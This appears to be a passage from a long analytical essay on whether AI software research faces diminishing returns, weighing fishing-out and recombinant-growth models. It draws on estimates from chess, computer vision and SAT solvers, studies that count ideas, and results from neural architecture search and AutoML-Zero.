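Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved in small steps for years. A network of computers tests whether each change its developers propose makes the program play better. To measure $A$, the researchers converted each gain in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect. For $R$, they used the number of tests run per day. Their statistical model allowed for sudden jumps because efficiency rose sharply in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

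The estimates were 0.39 for $\lambda$ and 0.48 for $\beta$. Doubling the number of tests therefore sped up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency cut the growth rate by 28% if the number of tests stayed the same. The resulting $r$ was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

The rough method divides the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of tests (23%), which gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The method is reliable only under conditions that the chess data did not meet, such as steady exponential growth in both series. The figure of 5 for Moore's Law comes from the same method and could also be far from the true value, although for the US economy the careful estimate, about 0.25, was close to the rough one.

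For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only the average rate of progress over a long period. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median $r$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
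| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A field's $r$ is different from how fast it improves. Linear programming improved about eight times more slowly than computer vision, but its median $r$ is not much lower, because its research effort also grew slowly.

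All four medians are above 1, but the evidence behind them is thin. One fact about progress can't determine three or more unknown quantities, so the researchers began with a very broad guess (a median $r$ of 1, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5) and adjusted it. They couldn't test whether the equation fitted. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it relies on an inferred doubling time. Erdil and colleagues used the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law for the algorithms because a paper on the subject had reported that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

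The answer depends largely on which evidence is used. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives the most weight to chess because its data are by far the best. In Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because it is closest to current AI. They then raise their estimate of $r$. Including improvements made after training and methods that let a model run faster might double it, and counting the many new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is that $r$ is about 1 to 4.

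Both choices are reasonable, but the upward adjustments are judgments, and no data support their size. The problem with the chess estimate is that it measures effort by the number of tests, which run on computers, so it may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to researchers.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI and calls the uncertainty substantial. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the earlier studies agree that $\beta$ is positive, so progress would slow if research effort stopped growing and AI did not contribute.

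Errors in either series directly affect $r$. Suppose the compute needed for a given language-model performance halves every eight months, which is 1.5 halvings a year. Then $r$ is about 1.5 if research effort doubles every year, and about 0.75 if it doubles every six months. Both growth rates could describe the same field, depending on whether we count everyone in machine learning or only people who train large language models. A young specialty starts with very few people, so the narrower count tends to grow faster, which makes $r$ look smaller. Estimates of progress are at least as uncertain. Published estimates include both 3x and 16x a year, and using the higher figure instead of the lower one would multiply $r$ by 2.5.

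### Researchers and computing power grew together

The most serious weakness of estimates that count only people as research effort is that they leave out computing power, which AI researchers had more of almost every year. Some of the progress these estimates attribute to people may have come from the extra experiments that computing power allowed.

The problem is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year while the number of researchers grows by half a doubling and experiment compute by 1.5 doublings. Counting only researchers gives $r = 1.5/0.5 = 3$. But suppose that effort really depends equally on both inputs:

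$$R = L^{0.5}E^{0.5}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is experiment compute. Effort then grows by $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1$ doubling a year, and $r = 1.5$. If compute stops growing, doubling the labour adds only half a doubling of effort, and so only 0.75 doublings of efficiency. The same history is thus compatible with returns to labour of 3 or 0.75, depending on how much of the work the extra compute did.

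Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the effects of labour and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two plausible models of how the two combine, and got opposite answers about whether one can replace the other. More data of the same kind would not help much, because the effects can only be separated if labour and compute vary independently. Chan and colleagues think better estimates will require companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

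Growing compute may also have hidden some of the rise in difficulty. Forethought suggests that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale as larger training runs became possible. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already looked, and $\beta$ could be much higher than it was historically. Largely for these reasons, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for $r$ to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware stays constant. Epoch AI also observes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which could mean that better hardware made the software discoveries possible.

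Fast progress may also have increased research effort, because success attracts people and money. To isolate the effect of effort on progress, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed effort without otherwise affecting progress. They found no suitable candidate, even for chess, and say their estimate could therefore be biased in either direction.

An $r$ from about 0.5 to 2 seems plausible for AI software on fixed hardware. The historical estimates make values above 1 quite believable, but they come from a period when compute kept growing.

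### The burden of knowledge

Research can also become harder because people have more to learn before they can contribute. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. If the burden is growing, we would expect researchers to train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, so that each member needs to know only part of the field.

In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for signs of this trend in 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-established journals and conferences, and in 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. Using the same journals and conferences throughout reduced the risk that differences between their standards would distort the results. Over time, the average paper had more co-authors and cited more earlier work, and both numbers rose faster among the preprints. Other researchers had found similar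 trends in mathematics and economics.

Harrison at first called this good evidence of a growing burden. In a comment, Aaron Scher replied that academic habits could explain most of it. For example, universities may now expect graduate students to publish more papers, and collaborating is one way to do that. Scher also suspected that the number of papers has grown faster than the number of researchers, which would seem to suggest that ideas are getting easier to find. Harrison conceded that he had worded his conclusion too strongly and that the counts added only a little support to what he already believed. He still believed the burden was growing because of other evidence, including the age at which people innovate, how narrowly they specialise, and trends in patents. Academic habits can't explain, for instance, why inventors increasingly collaborate on patents.

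Scher's objection seems right. Co-author and reference counts show how people produce papers, but not how much the papers improve AI. A longer reference list could mean that authors needed more background, or just that there was more to cite and it was easier to find. A longer author list could mean that the work needed several kinds of expertise, or that training a large model took a lot of engineering. Scher's comparison of papers with people has the same flaw, since it counts a paper that improves efficiency by 1% as much as one that doubles it. We can't estimate $\beta$ from any of these counts.

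If the burden is real, though, it affects what the estimates of $r$ mean for automated research. Fewer remaining ideas and longer training both reduce what a human researcher achieves in a year, and $\beta$ in the Jones equation combines both effects. Harrison notes that an AI system able to read every relevant paper almost instantly would not face the same burden. So estimates based on human researchers could overstate how quickly the work gets harder for AI systems, if those systems can use what they read.

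## Can each discovery make more discoveries possible?

In the fishing-out model, each discovery makes the next one harder, but in models of recombinant growth, each discovery becomes a component of later ones. The number of algorithms within reach could therefore grow even as researchers discover some of them. This wouldn't necessarily speed up progress, because researchers would still have to find out which algorithms work.

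### Counting combinations

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats one of Weitzman's examples, in which Thomas Edison described arriving at a domestic lighting network by combining his electric light with the existing system for distributing gas.

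The number of ways to combine two ideas grows much faster than the number of ideas. With $n$ ideas there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110.

Suppose researchers in a field with 100 ideas can test 500 pairs of ideas a year, and one test in 50 produces a useful new idea. After a year, they have found 10 new ideas. The field's 110 ideas make 5,995 pairs, so even after subtracting the 500 already tested, the backlog of untested pairs has grown from 4,950 to 5,495. Because the backlog will keep growing, the number of discoveries depends on how many pairs researchers can test and what fraction of them work, and a larger backlog wouldn't increase it.

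This is why Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our capacity to process potential ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them. A larger backlog helps only if researchers can pick out the better pairs without testing them all, which is one reason Bazzichi and colleagues model AI as helping to combine distant ideas.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that can be reached in one step from what already exists. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but each of those inventions brought it closer. In the same way, the number of AI algorithms within reach could grow even if the total number of possible algorithms stays fixed.

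Koppl, Devereaux, Kauffman and colleagues (2018) used a simple model of this process to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. The number of goods grows slowly for a very long time because there are few to combine, but it is certain to explode eventually. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that discusses the model, notes that it requires only people who tinker at random and notice when something is useful, not particular institutions or a profit motive.

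This is little more than suggestive as a guide to AI. Koppl and colleagues think the same process ran for at least 200,000 years before the takeoff, so even if we know that a field grows by combination, we can't tell whether it is near an explosion or still in the long period of slow growth before one.

### The best of many tries

Counting ideas also leaves out how good they are. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws. Each draw is an idea with some productivity, and people use only the best one found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, explains when this process produces steady growth, and then combines it with Weitzman's idea. (This is Charles Jones, who also wrote the 1995 paper behind the fishing-out equation.)

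If ideas are independent draws from the same distribution, then after researchers have tested $K$ of them, the next one beats the record with a probability of about $1/K$. Jones compares this to the chance that today's temperature is the highest in $K$ days of records. The chance is the same whether brilliant ideas are fairly common or extremely rare. But the size of each improvement depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better.

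In an exponential tail, the probability that an idea has productivity above $x$ is $e^{-\theta x}$, where a larger $\theta$ makes good ideas rarer. Among $K$ ideas we should expect $K e^{-\theta x}$ to exceed $x$. The best idea, $Z$, will usually lie near the level that about one idea exceeds, so we can set this number to 1:

$$K e^{-\theta Z} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z = \frac{\ln K}{\theta}$$

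In a Pareto tail, the probability is $x^{-\beta}$ instead. The same step gives

$$K Z^{-\beta} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z = K^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows typical values of the best idea when $\theta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$.

| Ideas tested | Best idea, exponential tail | Best idea, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 31,600 |

With the exponential tail, testing a thousand times as many ideas always adds 6.9 to the value of the best one. If the number of tests grows by a steady percentage every year, the best idea improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth shrinks towards zero. With the Pareto tail, its percentage growth stays constant. Kortum therefore had to assume a Pareto tail to explain steady economic growth, which Jones finds uncomfortable.

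### When the number of tries explodes

Jones's alternative is to change the number of draws. Suppose each idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of $N$ ingredients. There are then $2^N$ recipes, or 1,024 for ten ingredients and about a million for twenty. Putting $K = 2^N$ into the formula for an exponential tail gives

$$Z = \frac{\ln 2^N}{\theta} = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta}\,N$$

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and each doubling improves the best recipe by a fixed amount. The best recipe therefore improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, because the logarithm that slowed progress before now cancels the exponential growth in recipes. If researchers increase the number of ingredients by 5% every year, the best recipe also gets 5% better every year, even without a Pareto tail.

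The result still depends on the tail of the distribution of recipes' productivity. If the distribution is normal, the best recipe improves at half the rate at which ingredients accumulate. With a somewhat thicker tail, such as the lognormal, growth accelerates without limit. With a much thinner one, such as the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for human lifespans, even this many recipes produce only a fixed absolute improvement each year. Nobody has measured which of these distributions describes AI algorithms.

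It is also far from clear that anyone could test so many recipes, since forty ingredients make about a trillion. Jones's main answer is that most combinations are obviously bad, like the "chicken ice cream" that the economist George Akerlof reportedly raised in an early seminar on the subject. Jones adds that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most of the possible ones.

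I find this answer only partly convincing for machine learning. Researchers can dismiss many combinations at a glance, but small tests of the rest can give misleading results, and large tests are expensive. Jones also assumes that the recipes' productivities are independent. Two training methods that share 39 of 40 components usually perform similarly, so a trillion recipes could amount to far fewer independent tries. Jones leaves the case of correlated productivities to future work, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less similar.

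Patent counts offer a test of the two models. In Kortum's model, each new record is a large proportional improvement, so a constant number of them each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's, a typical record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth needs a rising number. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours his combinatorial model, though he acknowledges that legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent.

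Jones's model also needs a growing supply of ingredients, and the patent evidence on this is less encouraging. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes an analysis of US patents that found that inventors kept producing new combinations while the creation of new building blocks slowed significantly. The analysis still describes the space of combinations as practically infinite. But if ingredients stopped arriving altogether, the number of possible recipes would stop growing, and researchers would be depleting a very large but fixed pool.

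### From attention to reasoning models

In the history of language models, some discoveries have made others possible. In 2014, researchers working on machine translation introduced attention. Earlier neural networks had compressed a whole sentence into one summary before translating it. With attention, the network computes how relevant each input word is to each output word, and uses those scores to take a weighted average of the input. At first, researchers added attention to networks that still processed text one word at a time.

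The Transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and used other existing parts, such as shortcuts that carry signals past a layer unchanged. It dropped word-by-word reading, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once. This made very large training runs practical.

Developers then combined the Transformer with an old objective, predicting the next word, and with huge amounts of web text. The resulting pretrained models could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do, and they sometimes did them well.

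That made reinforcement learning on the models' outputs worthwhile. The system makes many attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts score better than others. A network that picked words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-word answer about once in $10^{94}$ attempts, so it would have nothing to learn from. A pretrained model might get the answer right once in ten attempts. Developers first used this training to make models follow instructions, and later to produce reasoning models.

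Reinforcement learning and neural language models were both familiar long before this. A count of pairs in 2010 would have included their combination, but it was of little use until one of the two improved. This supports the idea of an adjacent possible, in which a discovery can make an old and apparently useless combination useful. It also means that the number of combinations is a poor measure of what a field can achieve.

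The chain is weaker evidence about what would happen on fixed hardware. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, and pretraining became impressive only when developers could run very large ones, so more computing power helped make each step possible. Tracing successes backwards is also bound to turn up earlier discoveries that proved useful, while the combinations that led nowhere have mostly been forgotten.

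### Breaking papers into known parts

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, tried to measure how much of AI research consists of combining ideas. They named their system after a medieval philosopher who built a device to generate knowledge by combining concepts marked on rotating disks. Their version has one disk each for themes (such as efficiency), domains (such as machine translation) and methods (such as linear attention). They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract these elements from 7,483 papers at six machine learning and language conferences held between 2022 and 2024. After merging similar entries, they had 682 themes, 633 domains and 866 methods.

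The same model could decompose 99.5% of the papers' titles into elements from these lists. Scientists may well mostly recombine existing ideas, but this result is weak support for recombinant growth because the test was almost impossible to fail. The researchers had built the lists from the papers they were testing, so a paper with a radically new method could pass too, since its own method would be on the list. The model that extracted the elements also judged whether they fitted, and the categories are so broad that nearly any paper will have a theme, a domain and a method.

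Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the model only a paper's elements and asking it to propose the title. They counted a success if the words shared by the proposed and actual titles made up at least 30% of all the different words in the two. For example, two eight-word titles would pass with four words in common. Even by this loose standard, the model succeeded for only 16.4% of papers. For COLT, a conference on learning theory, it decomposed every title but reconstructed only 8.2%. For the 2022 meeting of ACL, a conference on language processing, it decomposed 99.2% and reconstructed 19.9%. The elements evidently capture theory papers much less fully, even though the decomposition scores hardly differ between fields.

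Reconstruction is also flawed, because the same idea can have a title with entirely different words. The size of the space may be a more useful number. Choosing one element from each disk gives $682 \times 633 \times 866$, or about 374 million combinations. Listing them is trivial, and neither test shows which would improve an AI system. Zhao and colleagues similarly write that diversity and coverage do not establish that ideas are novel or useful.

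### Counting ideas as they appear and disappear

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked ideas over time in about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new when it first becomes stable and dead after three years without being stable, although it can come back. They then counted the active ideas, which are the nouns that have been stable at some point and are not currently dead.

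They divided the history into three cycles, separated by AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of deep learning, and the Transformer in 2017. For each cycle, they fitted the number of active ideas to an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling and, after a certain year, begins to decay. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has begun to bend downward before reaching a new ceiling.

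Lu and colleagues think that breakthroughs exhaust the ideas around them by attracting too much attention. They measured the concentration of attention with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers spread their keywords evenly and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory, 54% were into AI. If more people work on the winning method, fewer maintain the unfashionable ideas that the next breakthrough might need. This differs from both fishing-out and simple recombination because the pool of ideas shrinks through neglect. The explanation is plausible, since neural networks were a minority interest for decades.

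The evidence for exhaustion is much weaker than the evidence for concentration. Lu and colleagues say that the period after 2022 has too little data for a definitive claim, but the earlier cycles have little data too. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, contains only about six annual observations, so a good fit is almost guaranteed. Stable nouns may also be undercounted at the end of the series. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if at least ten papers also use it in 2025, but the data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, when databases usually haven't indexed many of that year's papers. The missing papers could bend the curve downward even if nobody had abandoned any ideas.

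Nouns are also a questionable proxy for ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before 2014, and "transformer" was already the name of an electrical device, so two of the most important discoveries in the field would probably not have registered as new nouns, while the name of a short-lived piece of software easily could. A word can also disappear because researchers found a better name for the idea or now take the idea for granted. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases of several nouns, which helps with ambiguous words but not with the other problems.

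Above all, a count of ideas doesn't measure what they achieve. Lu and colleagues find the most severe exhaustion in a period when, by most estimates, the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose severalfold a year. A field can therefore improve very quickly, at least for a while, even as it uses fewer distinct ideas.

### Replacing ideas instead of combining them

A different objection is that combination is the wrong model of progress. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) argue in *Displacing Science* that important ideas usually replace others that did the same job, as light bulbs replaced candles. They add that combining things that do different jobs, such as a microwave oven and a television, can be surprising without being useful.

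They measured replacement with an index based on later citations:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, $N_j$ is the number that cite both, and $N_k$ is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, $D = 0.4$, and the new paper has largely replaced its references in later citations. The measure of combination is whether a paper cites journals that rarely appear together.

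Across 41 million journal articles published from 1965 to 2020, the share with unusual combinations rose from 40% to 55%, while the share with $D$ above zero fell from 50% to 20%. If unusual combinations drove breakthroughs, more of them should have produced more breakthroughs. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that the two measures are negatively correlated across fields, periods and team sizes. It gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which cited only the mainstream logicians anyone would have expected and changed the field by challenging them.

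The fall in $D$ is less alarming than it looks. The number of papers with very high scores stayed about the same, so their share fell partly because researchers published many more ordinary papers. Other researchers attribute the trend to errors in the data or to the growing number of citations per paper. The analysis also leaves out conference papers, which include much of the most important machine learning research.

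I doubt that replacement and combination are alternatives in AI. The Transformer combined attention with other known parts, and it replaced the LSTM. In Jones's model, too, the best recipe combines old ingredients and replaces the previous best recipe. Li and colleagues' measure of combination would miss much of this, because it records which journals a paper cites, not which components its method contains.

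Their argument does matter for the size of the stock. Ideas that do the same job are an extreme case of overlapping gains, since a developer with ten optimizers will use only the best one. New combinations could therefore keep adding possible discoveries without adding much to the total improvement.

### When both models fit the same history

Fishing-out and recombination sound like opposite predictions, but they can produce identical data on effort and progress. In Kortum's model with a Pareto tail, $Z = K^{1/\beta}$. If each unit of research effort $R$ adds one draw, so that $dK/dt = R$, then

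$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,R\,Z^{1-\beta}$$

If $Z$ is algorithmic efficiency, this is the fishing-out equation with $\lambda = 1$ and the same $\beta$. But here progress gets harder because the record is harder to beat, not because the pool of ideas has shrunk.

Jones's combinatorial model leads to the same place. He assumes that researchers add ingredients according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha R^{\lambda} N^{\varphi}$$

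where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varphi$ is positive if past ingredients make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. With an exponential tail, efficiency is proportional to $N$, so we can replace $N$ with efficiency and absorb the difference into the constant. The result is again the fishing-out equation, now with $\beta = 1 - \varphi$.

The returns to research are therefore $r = \lambda/(1-\varphi)$. If there is no duplication ($\lambda = 1$), $r$ is 1 when past ingredients neither help nor hinder ($\varphi = 0$) and 2 when they help moderately ($\varphi = 0.5$). With a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, these values fall to 0.5 and 1. So recombination is compatible with every value of $r$ that seems plausible for AI software. Jones also assumes that $\varphi$ is below 1, in which case the percentage progress of a fixed number of researchers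 would keep slowing, despite the enormous number of recipes.

Data on individual improvements could help distinguish the models. If tests grow at a steady rate, Kortum's model implies a constant number of improvements each year, whose average percentage gain stays the same. Jones's model implies a growing number of smaller improvements. A combinatorial process with a thicker tail, such as the lognormal, would be easier to recognise, because if research effort grew at a steady rate, the percentage growth of efficiency would eventually rise without limit. In the fishing-out equation with a positive $\beta$, that growth would settle at a constant rate.

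The models could also apply on different timescales. The chess program Stockfish showed signs of fishing-out while its developers made small changes to it. In 2020 they added a neural network, an ingredient from outside the program. Nobody could have predicted the resulting jump by fitting the fishing-out equation to earlier years. A recombinant model would have allowed for the jump but could not have predicted its timing.

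## What did neural architecture search and automated optimizer discovery yield?

Automated search gives some evidence of what happens when researchers can test far more ideas than they could by hand. Between about 2016 and 2023, several teams had computers generate and test machine learning methods without help from language models. The searches covered thousands of designs, or trillions when each test was tiny. They produced a few useful methods, but the gains usually shrank when the methods were compared with stronger baselines, and people had already done much of the design work by deciding what the computer could try.

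### How architecture search works

Neural architecture search is automated search over neural network designs. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide it into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can express. The search strategy determines which of them to try next. The performance estimate is an estimate of how good each design is, which the strategy uses to select the next ones. Fully training every candidate takes too much compute, so researchers train candidates briefly or train small versions of them.

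Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started the recent wave of this work at Google. Their main task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A small network called the controller wrote out a design one choice at a time, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer and which earlier layers fed into it. The system built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the data, and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. It then changed the controller's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

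$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\,(R_k-b)$$

where $m$ is the number of networks in the batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ choices, $R_k$ is the reward for network $k$ (based on its accuracy) and $b$ is a running average of past accuracies. If a network scores above $b$, all the choices in it become more likely. The method can't tell which choice deserved the credit, so it needs a lot of networks.

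Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. They don't state how long this took, but a later survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days, which would make the total 22,400 GPU-days.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design. Another version of the human design reached 3.46%, but it used a parameter-saving trick that Zoph and Le had not used. Zoph and Le also made some of the design choices themselves. When the controller had to choose one more property of each layer, its lowest error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%. The error fell to 4.47% after they allowed two pooling layers (which shrink the image) at fixed positions and had the controller design blocks of three layers. It fell to 3.65% after they added 40 filters to every layer.

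### Random search as a control

Zoph and Le found that their controller did better than random search on a language task. Later methods needed far less compute, mostly because of weight sharing, in which all candidates reuse one set of parameters instead of each training from scratch. ENAS, the first of these, took about ten hours on a single GPU. But the researchers who developed these methods hardly tested them against random search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the ENAS paper compared its method with one random design, and that the paper on DARTS, a leading successor, used eight on the same language task.

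Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU-days DARTS had used. They trained each random design for one pass through the data, trained the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this, which let them try more than 300 designs. They also tried random search with weight sharing. The table shows results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

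| Network design | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's, at a similar size to the others | 64.0 |
| ENAS | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when others retrained it |
| DARTS | 55.7 as published, 55.9 in a rerun |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5, then 56.5 in a second run |
| LSTM with better regularisation (human design) | 57.3 |
| LSTM with a more flexible output layer (human design) | 54.4 |

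Random search roughly matched the specialised methods. The LSTM rows count more heavily against automated search, because Zoph and Le had set out to beat the LSTM. Within about two years, people had improved the LSTM's training and output by more than the search had gained by replacing it. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

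*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used an even weaker baseline than random search. Random search keeps the best of many random designs, but this baseline was the average result of ten random designs, with no selection among them. On Penn Treebank the random designs averaged a perplexity of 60.1, better than DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) and about equal to ENAS (59.9). On CIFAR-10 all three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point.

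Weight sharing was partly to blame for the search strategies' poor results. Yu and colleagues ranked candidate networks by their scores with shared parameters and again after training each one separately. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.004 for language networks and 0.195 for image networks. The shared-parameter scores were therefore nearly worthless as a guide for the search strategies. When the researchers trained the image candidates separately, the strategies beat random designs by a significant margin.

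There is also direct evidence that random search missed better designs. NASBench-101 is a dataset that records the accuracy of about 423,000 image networks, so researchers can look up the best one. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 of them reached 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best network in the dataset reaches 94.18%. Closing that gap would remove only about 8% of the errors.

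### Why the search space did much of the work

If almost any design in a search space performs well, whoever designed the space deserves most of the credit. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS used, and all of them reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. People had already fixed the overall layout, and the search only filled in the details of a small block that the network repeated many times.

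Yang and colleagues found that how they trained the networks mattered much more than which operations the search could use. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, while adding known training tricks improved accuracy by over three points. They also compared eight search methods with random designs on five datasets. Some methods did worse than the average random design, particularly on datasets other than CIFAR-10, the one their inventors had tuned them on.

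*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, a 2017 follow-up to Zoph and Le's work, describes the design of a new search space as its key contribution. Random search still often matches structured methods on a fixed budget. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) attributes this to random search doing well when performance depends on only a few of the available choices.

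The 214 designs also provide a rare measurement of how quickly good ideas run out, which determines the value of extra tries in Jones's model of combinations. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best was 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of that size from a normal distribution, the best is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the results show no sign of a thick tail of rare, exceptionally good designs. If the distribution is normal, trying a thousand times as many designs would raise the best accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Some of the spread was luck, since retraining the same design with different random numbers changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

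This seems to be good evidence that little remained to find in that space, but we can infer almost nothing from it about algorithms outside that space. A space built from familiar layers could not have contained an architecture as different from existing ones as the Transformer was from the LSTM.

### Starting from more basic operations

One response is to give the computer simpler building blocks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms built from 65 operations, most of them taught in high-school mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. An evolutionary search repeatedly picked the best of a few programs drawn at random from the population, copied it with a random change, and discarded the oldest program.

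Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in $10^7$ did as well as the standard method, and on some simple tasks only one in $10^{12}$ did. The tasks were tiny, so each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments used 10,000 processes, each on its own core. At the default length of five days, one search would use 50,000 core-days and test roughly ten trillion programs.

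In one experiment, an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the method for calculating how each parameter contributed to an error. But the researchers had restricted that search to operations found in simple neural networks and fixed the length of the programs. Without those restrictions, the best program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a simple neural network. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its learning steps and combined the parameters from different stages of training.

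People already knew all of these techniques. The search could not have found some much more important ones, such as convolution, because its programs had no practical way to express them. Real and colleagues also had to analyse the winning code by hand and separate out constants that happened to work only on the search tasks. The result is an impressive demonstration that blind search can reach ideas that took people decades, but it yielded essentially no new algorithms that developers could use.

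*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) also searched over low-level operations, but took the more practical approach of starting from a working Transformer, because 78% of random programs of similar length became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search tested about 25,000 variants for an average of 1.1 hours each on Google's TPU chips, or roughly 1,150 TPU-days in total.

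Two simple changes produced most of the gain:

- Squared ReLU replaces the function $\max(0,x)$ inside each layer with $\max(0,x)^2$.
- A small convolution inside the attention mechanism mixes each word's features with those of the two words before it.

The search also produced many changes that weren't worth keeping. One multiplied signals by −1.12, which had no effect, and another generally made the model worse. A third helped a lot in small models but less in large ones. People had to sort through the changes and recommend the two that worked reliably.

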